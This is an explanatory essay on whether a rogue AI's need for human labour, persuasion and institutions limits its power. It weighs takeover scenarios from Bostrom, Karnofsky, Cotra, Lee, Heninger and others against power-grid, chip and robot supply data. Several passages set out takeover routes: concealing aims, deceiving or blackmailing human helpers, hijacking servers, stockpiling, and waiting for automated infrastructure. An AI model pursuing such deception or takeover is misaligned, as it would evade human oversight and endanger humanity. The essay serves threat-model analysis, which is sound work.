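# Limits on the Power of a Rogue AI: Human Labour, Persuasion, Fear and Institutions

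## What it means for a rogue AI to depend on people

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and *rogue* if it acts on those goals against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Since the 1960s some researchers have feared that a rogue system much more intelligent than its makers would end up ruling them. This outcome is usually called *takeover*, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people survive.

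A rogue AI would start out as software on other people's computers, with no hands, territory or legal authority. For much of what it might do, it would need people who work for it, believe it, fear it or give it access. People disagree about whether this need is a serious limit, and the answer affects which *threat model* to plan around. A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what resources. If the limit is real and lasting, locks on laboratories and human signatures on orders provide a great deal of safety. If it is weak or temporary, safety depends almost entirely on the AI's goals.

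Part of the dispute comes from treating capability and power as the same thing. *Capability* is what a system can work out or do when given access; *power* is what it can bring about in the world against opposition. A bookkeeper may know exactly how to empty her firm's bank account, but if every payment needs a director's signature, she cannot take the money on her own. She could trick a director into signing, find one who wants a share, or threaten one. She could also do her job well for years, until the directors tire of the paperwork and give her signing rights. A rogue AI could gain power in the same ways, but unlike the bookkeeper, it might also build something that makes the people it depends on unnecessary.

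### The fast-takeover story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. In the version Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, this happens within minutes, hours or days. The resulting system has what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists six: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

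Bostrom's scenario then has a covert stage and an open one. The AI hides its aims, behaves well, and uses hacking or social manipulation to escape its confinement. It acquires money and computers and develops a technology that its opponents cannot match. It waits until resistance would be useless and then strikes, perhaps with self-replicating nanotechnology or an engineered virus. This is a *unilateral takeover*, in which the AI needs no human help, knowing or unknowing, at the decisive stage. Bostrom warns readers not to focus on the details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human can think of. The scenario is therefore hard to refute by objecting to the nanotechnology, and it depends on the abstract premise that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find some way to take over.

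Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought AI could be dangerous without that premise. In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed AI systems no cleverer than people that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. According to estimates he took from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of US military personnel, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

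Karnofsky doubts that people could simply switch off the servers, because he expects the AIs to behave until they have somewhere safe to run. They might find security holes in a company's systems and use its servers for their own work while making them look busy with the company's. Or they might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later, and have those allies buy property and servers. The authorities would find these hard to spot because humans would own them on paper. The AIs could keep recruiting, developing weapons and building robots from such a headquarters until attacking it looked as unattractive as attacking a small armed country does today.

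In both accounts, the AI relies on people. Bostrom's AI uses social manipulation to escape and to gather support, and Karnofsky's AIs need someone to sign the lease. But Bostrom and Karnofsky deny that such help is scarce. They suppose that a capable AI could get enough of it early on, cheaply and without giving itself away, and then stop needing it.

### The argument from dependence

Sceptics have attacked that supposition from several sides. Put together, their case has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

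1. *Harm on a large scale needs physical or institutional action.* The record of cyberattacks bears on this, because it gives some idea of how much damage software can do by itself.
2. *An AI lacks the means for such action.* This turns on the number and durability of robots, on how much human repair work keeps data centres and power stations running, and on how much authority companies and armies have already handed to software.
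3. *People must therefore supply the means.* Cases in which AI systems have hired, deceived or recruited people show what that looks like in practice. The step fails once there is a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems that could maintain and copy themselves, with their own robots, factories and power supply, if every human died.
4. *People can be persuaded, paid or frightened only within limits.* Experiments on persuasion measure one of those limits, and the history of extortion and of dictatorship has something to say about another.
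5. *So the AI's power is limited.* This follows only if the limits in step 4 are tight compared with the amount of help the AI needs, and only for as long as steps 2 and 3 hold.

Three terms relevant to step 4 need definitions. *Persuasion* is any influence through communication that aims to change what someone believes or does. *Manipulation* is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. *Coercion* gets someone to act by threatening harm, and it can succeed even if the person still thinks the act is wrong. A limit on one does not necessarily limit the others. For example, a guard whom no argument would convince to open a gate may still open it if someone threatens his children.

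### Who holds it, and on what grounds

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in May 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee calls the first three steps "physicalism" and Bostrom's camp "singularists". Lee, a physicalist, argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, that a rogue AI starts with none of them, and that the safest course is to keep people firmly in charge of physical things. His main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that such a weapon was possible, he could not build one himself, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt. The work took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and in 1945 the president, not the physicists, decided what to do with the result. An AI with an idea for a superweapon would be in Szilard's position, and would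 also have to keep control of the weapon once others had built it.

Lee doubts that a rogue AI could get the human help it needs through persuasion. He argues that people trust old friends more than strangers and a face more than a voice on the telephone, and an AI has no friends and no face. It might fool some people into sending money, but it would need co-conspirators who work for months or years and keep the secret from their families. He also takes comfort from the record of attacks on infrastructure. An expert he consulted named three as the most important of the previous 15 years: the worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 hack that cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline. Lee thinks such attacks would remain a nuisance even if AI made them 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging.

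The Szilard story is stronger evidence than the rest. The three incidents show only what human hackers chose and managed to do before 2023, which is a poor guide to the most that hacking could achieve. The point about co-conspirators holds only if helpers must know what they are helping with, and most of the helpers Karnofsky describes need not know. Lee offered no measurements to support his claims about trust, and researchers have since made many.

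His physicalism also leaves a question open. Grant that the AI needs laboratories and factories: might great intelligence shrink the need, by getting the design right with hardly any trials? The most formal answer comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He writes an agent's effect on the world as

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C,$$

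where $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is usable knowledge and $C$ is control, the set of actions the agent can actually carry out, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Intelligence appears only in the first term, multiplied by the other two. With $C = 0$ the whole sum is zero, however large $I$ may be. With $C$ near 1 even a stupid agent does a lot. Luuk chose this form to express his assumptions and did not fit it to data, but it states the bookkeeper's problem compactly.

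New knowledge about the physical world comes from tests, and tests take time. Luuk models intelligence as a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the chance that an agent picks the best available hypothesis to test instead of picking at random. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses is worth testing, a random pick succeeds with probability $r$, and intelligence turns a share $\beta$ of the would-be failures into successes. The agent's chance of success at each pick is then $s(\beta) = r + \beta(1 - r)$, and a smart agent reaches its next success faster than a dull one by the factor

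$$M = \frac{s(\beta_{\text{smart}})}{s(\beta_{\text{dull}})}.$$

If two agents have intelligence levels $\beta$ of 0.9 and 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, $M$ is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. As good hypotheses become very rare, $M$ approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two levels. In Luuk's simulations, an agent with perfect judgement needed 9.4 units of time to finish its discoveries when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Compulsory authorizations hurt the clever agent most because it wasted so little time otherwise. In the digital setting, ten of them cut its lead over the ordinary agent from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

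How far this limits a real AI depends on what the model leaves out. Every agent in it runs one test at a time, and each test uses a fixed amount of resources. A cleverer scientist can also design a more informative experiment, run a thousand at once, or replace some with calculation, and the ceiling on $M$ does not account for any of these. The result is best read as a reason why thinking faster need not mean building faster. Luuk also identifies two cases where the limit is weak. In purely digital work, tests use almost no resources. And some machinery capable of catastrophe already exists behind narrow access restrictions, so an AI would only need to get past them, without discovering anything new. Step 1 of the sceptical argument is weakest in these two cases.

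Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes the link between intelligence and power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from a society that has accumulated discoveries and lets him use them, and what he may use depends on whether he has a job, a vote, or people who will listen to him. People could decline to give AI systems those things. They could also let the systems' owners keep the proceeds of AI labour, which is the default. Greater intelligence also doesn't seem to give people much control over others. On the estimates Grace cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence.

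Grace's argument works well against a lone superhuman mind. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that John von Neumann's arrival did not drastically shorten it. The argument works much less well against Karnofsky's scenario, in which several hundred million AI copies form a society. Grace herself exempts a "society-scale entity" from the point, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people both at absorbing humanity's stored information and at coordinating. The part of her argument about permissions still holds, but she thinks AIs that are allowed to speak freely could persuade people to hand over power. She came to regard existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, but saw no reason to call it overwhelmingly likely.

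Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology for four decades, is more dismissive. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats the idea of an all-capable machine as an illusion that distracts from governing real systems. He thinks the idea rests partly on the mistaken assumption that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical power. Computer scientists, he told Georgia Tech, "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". That is a fair warning about expertise, and it applies to guesses in either direction, because knowing how societies absorbed the telephone does not show how they would handle a technology that can make plans.

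A rogue AI would also have rivals. If it waits for a better moment, a newer and more capable system with other goals may appear before it acts. That gives it a reason to act before it is well prepared, and a failed attempt that killed people would bring monitoring and regulation that make the next attempt harder. Skill in one field also doesn't guarantee skill in another. Bobby Fischer, for example, played superb chess and believed absurd conspiracy theories. But companies are training AI systems to plan strategically, find security flaws, run organizations and get people to do things, which is close to the full set of skills a takeover would require. Rivalry also protects people only while the rival AIs don't cooperate, and Karnofsky worries most about the possibility that they will.

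### An older idea about obedience

Long before computers, political writers noticed that rulers depend on other people to exercise power. Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550 to explain how one man can dominate a nation. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and that his subjects lend him all the others. They can therefore end his power without fighting him if they stop serving. In 1741 David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers. Governments therefore rest on opinion, meaning people's belief that the ruler has a right to rule or that they benefit from his rule. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of resistance. He argued that a ruler's authority, skilled staff,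 material resources and ability to punish all depend on cooperation, which people can withdraw.

A rogue AI looks like an extreme case of La Boétie's tyrant, because it has no eyes or hands until people lend it some. La Boétie and Hume also explain why tyrants last. La Boétie describes a chain in which five or six men have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those. Hume adds that an emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. A ruler therefore needs willing help from a few people and only compliance from the rest. An AI might need even fewer helpers, for two reasons that did not apply to kings. First, people can refuse an order only if they recognize it as one, and someone who carries out an AI's plan may think it is an ordinary job. Second, machines can replace the guards, a possibility Hannah Arendt raised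 about robot soldiers in 1970.

### Four outcomes that need different amounts of help

How much help is enough depends on what the AI is trying to do.

*Surviving* means that a rogue AI stays in operation after the people responsible for it want it gone. This takes computing power and electricity, and the AI can steal both. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines, then runs the models on those machines' processors while it looks for more machines to infect. Nobody has to agree to help the virus. Technicians still keep the infected machines running, but they would do that anyway for their own reasons.

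*Causing damage* is what a rogue AI's dependence on people does least to prevent. An attack on a hospital's computers might need nobody's help, and a biological attack might need one deceived laboratory worker. Damage also does not have to last or leave the AI in control of anything, so an AI too weak to govern a village could still do a great deal of it.

*Ruling* is the outcome that La Boétie and Hume wrote about. It requires very many people to comply every day, despite opposition. But an AI that rules does not need to replace human workers, since the people it rules can keep running the mines and power stations. Whether an AI could rule therefore depends most on step 4, the limits of persuasion, pay and fear, and very little on robotics.

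To exterminate humanity, by contrast, an AI would have to be able to manage without people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a small team that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he reports that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. The last matters because even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to hunt them down after the society that maintained it had collapsed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Timothy Lee, Ajeya Cotra likewise says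 that self-sufficiency appears to be required for full extinction.

A rogue AI might not need to replace human labour before taking control. In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, points out that an AI which had already taken control could take as long as it liked to exterminate people. It could first have them build the robots it needed. So we can infer little about whether takeover is hard from evidence that extermination is hard today, and takeover alone would settle humanity's future.

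The argument from dependence concerns how much power a hostile AI could have. Whether AI systems will be misaligned is a separate question, which Vermeer and Karnofsky both set aside. The soundness of the argument has no bearing on any AI's aims. The measures that physicalism recommends are useful even if AI systems are not misaligned. Lee expects criminals and foreign governments to use AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, and cutting a power station off from the internet makes it harder for them to attack too.

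## The physical labour an AI needs to keep running

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone to forecast than "artificial general intelligence". Her definition requires AIs to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely without people. Just to stay running, they would have to keep repairing and replacing their equipment. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran out.

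The definition depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if human crews run all of them on the day everyone dies, it may not get robots in place before the power fails. People still work at every stage of the chain today, and the time their work can wait ranges from less than an hour to years.

### From the power station to the mine

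Electricity is among the most urgent needs. An engineer with long experience of power-station control rooms, who signs as SDStaff Una, once worked out for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope how long North America would have power in a zombie apocalypse. At a coal plant, bulldozers push coal onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply. On average, an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una's estimates differ widely between types of plant:

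| Type of plant | Running time with nobody there | Running time with operators but no fuel deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days, until pipeline pressure falls | Short, because most plants store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

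Power stations share a grid, so one that shuts down can drag others down with it. Una's informed guess is that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. She made it when coal supplied about half of US electricity, but the blackout of August 2003 supports it. More than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the damage. Most diesel backup generators would last no more than a day or two with nobody to refill the tank and check the oil, according to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013).

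Many of the failures in the first day, though, happen because nobody is paying attention. Software could monitor the gauges and respond to many of the alarms if it had access to the controls. An AI that already ran the control rooms would face the deadlines in the table's last column, some of which are months away. It might also do without the grid. National Geographic suggests that a local network of solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years.

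Cooling can fail faster still. The engineering consultancy Cundall warns that if cooling stops while batteries keep the computers running, the equipment can slow down or shut off within moments. The work that prevents this is often routine. *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports the owner's admission that in November 2025, staff and contractors at a data centre near Chicago failed to drain the cooling towers properly before a frost. Temperatures inside passed 38°C in freezing weather, and one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges stopped trading for ten hours. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes how the owner restarted some of the chillers and brought in temporary cooling equipment. The case shows that someone or something has to drain the towers, but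 not that only people can run a cooling system, since people caused the failure as well as ending it.

Computers break too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Software now handles many of these failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, but automatic recovery kept the job doing useful work 95–97% of the time.

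But software recovery mostly works around a broken part without repairing it. *Leto* (2026) cites a report from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same machines resolved only 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which it resolved 73%. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. In the cluster that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, machines stayed out of action mainly because they were waiting for an outside firm to service their chips.

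If nobody repaired anything and each failure at IBM's rates permanently removed one machine, between 54% and 78% of the machines would still work after a year, and between 5% and 30% after five years. Engineers planning data centres in orbit have considered running them without repairs, which *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) judges acceptable only while failures stay few. An AI could tolerate such losses better than a training job can, because one faulty GPU may halt a whole training run, whereas copies of a finished model can run separately and keep running when one fails. The building's shared equipment is a greater worry because losing one backup battery, generator or network switch can stop many machines at once. Replacing these is part of routine maintenance, according to *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics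 Systems?* (2023).

Even well-maintained chips wear out. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher writing for AI Impacts, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Replacing it requires a chip factory, which may be the hardest part of the supply chain to run without people. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *The Silicon Leash*, the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng writes that more than 5,000 suppliers support those machines, and that one factory costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

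The equipment alone is not enough either. According to dnhkng, over 90% of the chips that the Taiwanese company TSMC made with its 3-nanometre process in 2025 worked, against about 50% at Samsung, which uses the same machines. The blogger attributes the gap to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pick up on the job and never write down. For example, a morning shift may know that one tool runs slightly hot and adjust for it. TSMC trained the American engineers for its Arizona factory in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months. From all this dnhkng concludes that even a superintelligent AI would depend on people for at least 10 to 20 years, but that figure is a guess. Samsung's trouble shows how hard it is to copy a rival that guards its methods, whereas an AI already working inside TSMC's factories could learn alongside the staff.

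The factories depend on mines, refineries and ships. Globaia's atlas of AI's physical supply chain covers 109 stages and 394 sites. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. An AI that made no new chips could do without most of these places for years, though it would still need fuel and spare parts.

The most urgent work is often the simplest. Moving coal and draining cooling towers cannot wait long, but these jobs take much less skill than running a chip factory, which could stand idle for years before the AI ran out of chips.

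### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee, debating her in the magazine Asterisk later in 2026, put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median guess was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee first disagree about robot hands. Lee argues that dancing is easy for robots but handling objects is hard, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. A human hand is full of touch sensors and moves very precisely. Cotra suspects that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. She would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, since the answer would show whether the only obstacle is cost or whether nobody knows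 how to build one. But Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs, so his forecast can't be based only on the difficulty of making good hands.

An AI may still need human labour because robots need frequent repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days. Lee once reported on Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots seemed to work well and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but six years later they were still far from common. He blames some mixture of poor reliability, the human labour of maintenance and thin profits. In factories, he expects companies to keep choosing simple robots bolted to the floor, with a person nearby to load and fix them. Such a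 factory could automate 95–99% of a job and still need someone for the rest.

Cotra expects the AI industry to automate faster than lunch delivery, because it is less regulated and keen to automate itself. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Lee asks why replacing a chip factory's workers would be so profitable if the factory ran no faster without them. Cotra answers that TSMC is not expanding production fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that the United States lacks people with the right training. This is convincing for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of suppliers behind them, where automating any single job brings little reward. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that can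 learn many jobs at once, so her forecast is no more convincing than the case for such robots.

Lee illustrates the importance of tacit knowledge by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will by then have trained AI systems to do the work, because this is profitable. She adds that very capable AIs could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The reply about training is the stronger one, because Lee's story assumes that only humans ever had the knowledge. Learning by trial and error is limited by the time each trial takes, however clever the learner, as Luuk modelled.

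Machines other than conventional robots might also do this work. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, and no factory product heals like a cut finger. Living cells prove that self-repairing machinery made of common materials can exist, but not how long it would take to design. Neither Cotra nor Lee offers a measurement that would settle that question.

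### How many people, how many robots

AI would move from today's dependence on people to full self-sufficiency over a long period, needing fewer people every year. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how many people it takes to sustain the AI population. She guesses that it now takes tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Globaia's atlas is a start on such a map, but Cotra also wants to know what people and robots each do at every step.

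The number of workers an AI needs limits what it could do after an open break with humanity. While it needs tens of millions of people in many countries, it cannot survive unless a large part of the world keeps working for it. A medium-sized company, however, can recruit a few thousand workers. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

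Lee doubts that the number will fall that far for a long time. He can imagine an AI running a society by giving orders to people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he thinks this too would take tens of millions of people, because the work is spread over so many places. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams. Even if robots did 99% of each job, a person would still be needed at each place.

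The number of people an AI needs depends on how long it must last and how many copies it wants to run, so no single number fits every case. Keeping one data centre going for a year takes far fewer people than doubling the world's stock of chips.

Robots are what would bring the number down, and simple arithmetic shows how fast they could multiply. If makers build $P$ robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total built after $n$ years is

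$$P(2^n - 1).$$

Starting from 10,000 a year, this gives about 10 million robots in ten years and 100 million in between 13 and 14. But these totals include robots that have broken. If each robot lasts a fraction $L$ of a year and nobody repairs it, the number working at the end of year $n$ is $P \cdot 2^{n-1} \cdot L$. If robots last one year, 5.1 million are working after ten years, about half the total, because about half of them were made in the last year. If they last one week, about 98,000 are working. To have 10 million working robots that each last a week, production would have to keep doubling until the 17th year, when it would reach 655 million a year.

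Repairs reduce this problem, but they take labour too. If a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 50 hours, half of the fleet's work goes into repairs. If each repair takes 100 hours, repairs take up all of the fleet's work. If people do the repairs instead, the AI needs more people.

The real starting figure is already well above 10,000. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). At that pace, about 50,000 would ship over the full year, roughly what Counterpoint Research (2026) projected in August.

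| Robots built in the first year | Total built in ten years | Time until 100 million built | Working after ten years if each lasts a year | Working after ten years if each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 13–14 years | 5.1 million | 98,000 |
| 38,000 | 39 million | 11–12 years | 19 million | 370,000 |
| 50,000 | 51 million | Just under 11 years | 26 million | 490,000 |

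With a starting figure five times as high, the total reaches 100 million robots only a little over two years sooner. How long each robot lasts affects the result much more.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. All of these are far above the year before, and Counterpoint projects that shipments will more than triple in 2026, which is faster than annual doubling. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia, which counted just over 13,000 robots in 2025, forecasts that more than a million a year could ship by the early 2030s. That forecast implies that shipments will roughly double every year.

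Lee told Cotra that a rapid take-off in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have now taken off, but he also asked about cost and repairs, and most of the robots do little that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, over 60% went into entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, with only 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. Counterpoint's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations by 2027. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 robots by September. It told the Global Times that long-term maintenance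 is an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about which robots to start counting from, not how fast their numbers could grow. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the needed human abilities to 100 million or a billion of them, and annual doubling fits within that range. Cotra is willing to count from the robots on sale now, while Lee would wait for a robot that can work for years without constant repairs. Shipment counts cannot show whether such a robot exists.

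### Would killing everyone be suicide for the AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. Heninger replies in an essay for AI Impacts that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone in conditions like today's would probably also kill itself, because the dead would include the crews who run the power grid and the engineers who make the chips.

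Heninger argues that a clever AI that expected to work out the missing skills afterwards would be staking its whole future on something it had never tried. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because an AI running a chip factory is much easier to spot than one lying about its goals. Keeping the skilled workers alive and making them cooperate would also be hard, because there are so many of them in so many countries. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals it must survive to pursue, and Heninger accepts that an AI without such goals might kill people anyway.

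One commenter on the essay complained that Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. For instance, an AI could run on stockpiles. It would not need a chip factory when it strikes, as long as it was confident of having one before its chips ran out. With people gone, nearly all other demand for electricity would disappear, and the AI could use every coal heap and warehouse of spare parts. At IBM's failure rates, more than half of the machines would still work after a year without repairs.

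This is a good answer to the point about chip factories, but it does not explain how the AI would keep running through the first day. Something has to keep a few power stations running while the grid collapses, or restart them afterwards. EIA's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour*, based on a survey by the US government's energy statisticians, reports that some coal and nuclear plants needed more than half a day to reach full output. The AI would therefore need access to control rooms, and robots on site, before it attacked. No AI is known to have nearly that much, even though it is far short of a robot economy.

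An AI might need less labour if it could rebuild from a very small base. This could be a single chip able to run an AI as capable as a brilliant person, a solar panel, and two remotely controlled robots. The robots would scavenge chips and panels from houses and data centres, repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last for decades, so the AI could keep running after the grid collapsed. In time, the AIs could rebuild chip-making in a simpler form, using slow methods that no company would pay for today but that would suit a builder with no competitors.

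This is physically possible, but it depends on the durability that Lee finds missing. The robots multiply only if each one can build or restore more than one other before it fails for good. Otherwise, the AI ends up with a working chip but no working robots. The small base does weaken Heninger's point about detection, because an AI could rehearse with two robots and a heap of scrap in a rented warehouse, which would attract far less notice than practising in a chip factory.

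The AI could also wait while people build what it needs. Heninger expects an AI's preparations to give it away, but they would not look suspicious if they were its job. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will teach AI systems to run factories, mines and power stations because it is profitable, and a misaligned system could practise openly. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes a quicker plan in which an AI takes over one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots for about a year, and then attacks everyone else. The post concedes that the AI would be most vulnerable during the building, since other countries could see the work and strike. An AI that waited for companies to build the infrastructure as ordinary business would give other countries no reason to strike.

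Waiting is risky for the AI because, on Lee's forecast, it could last for decades, and in that time people might discover the AI's aims or replace it with a newer system. But waiting is the most complete answer to Heninger's argument, because the AI would no longer depend on human labour. Heninger gives a strong reason to doubt that an AI in today's world would gain anything by killing everyone at once. That reason weakens as the AI needs fewer people, and companies have commercial reasons to reduce that number even if no AI is scheming. The argument also does not apply to an AI that seizes control and keeps people working.

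## Hired helpers, deceived helpers and human allies

Until robots can do the work, an AI that needs something carried, signed or built has to get a person to do it. The person might take the job for ordinary pay because it looks innocent. They might believe they are working for a human employer or a human cause. Or they might know they are helping an AI against its makers' wishes, and do it anyway for money, for power or out of attachment to the AI.

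| Helper | What the AI must supply | What it gets | How the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paid for an innocent-looking task | Money, clear instructions and a way to check the result | Short, simple acts | Nobody does the job properly, or the worker finds it odd and tells someone |
| Someone deceived about whom they serve | A believable employer or cause, kept up for months | Skilled work over a long period, and access to places | The story falls apart, or the AI manages people badly |
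| An ally who knows | A reward worth the risk, and some reason to trust the AI | A legal owner for property, cover, perhaps territory and an army | The ally talks, cheats the AI or tries to take control of it |

### Paid errands

The website RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people in over 100 countries who will do jobs for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can connect to the site directly, post a job and pick a worker. The site holds the payment until the work is done. Alexander Liteplo launched it in February 2026.

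Many of the jobs are stunts. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes someone who stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The employer was a Hungarian artist, who paid $70. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The advertisement gave no reason for the task. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

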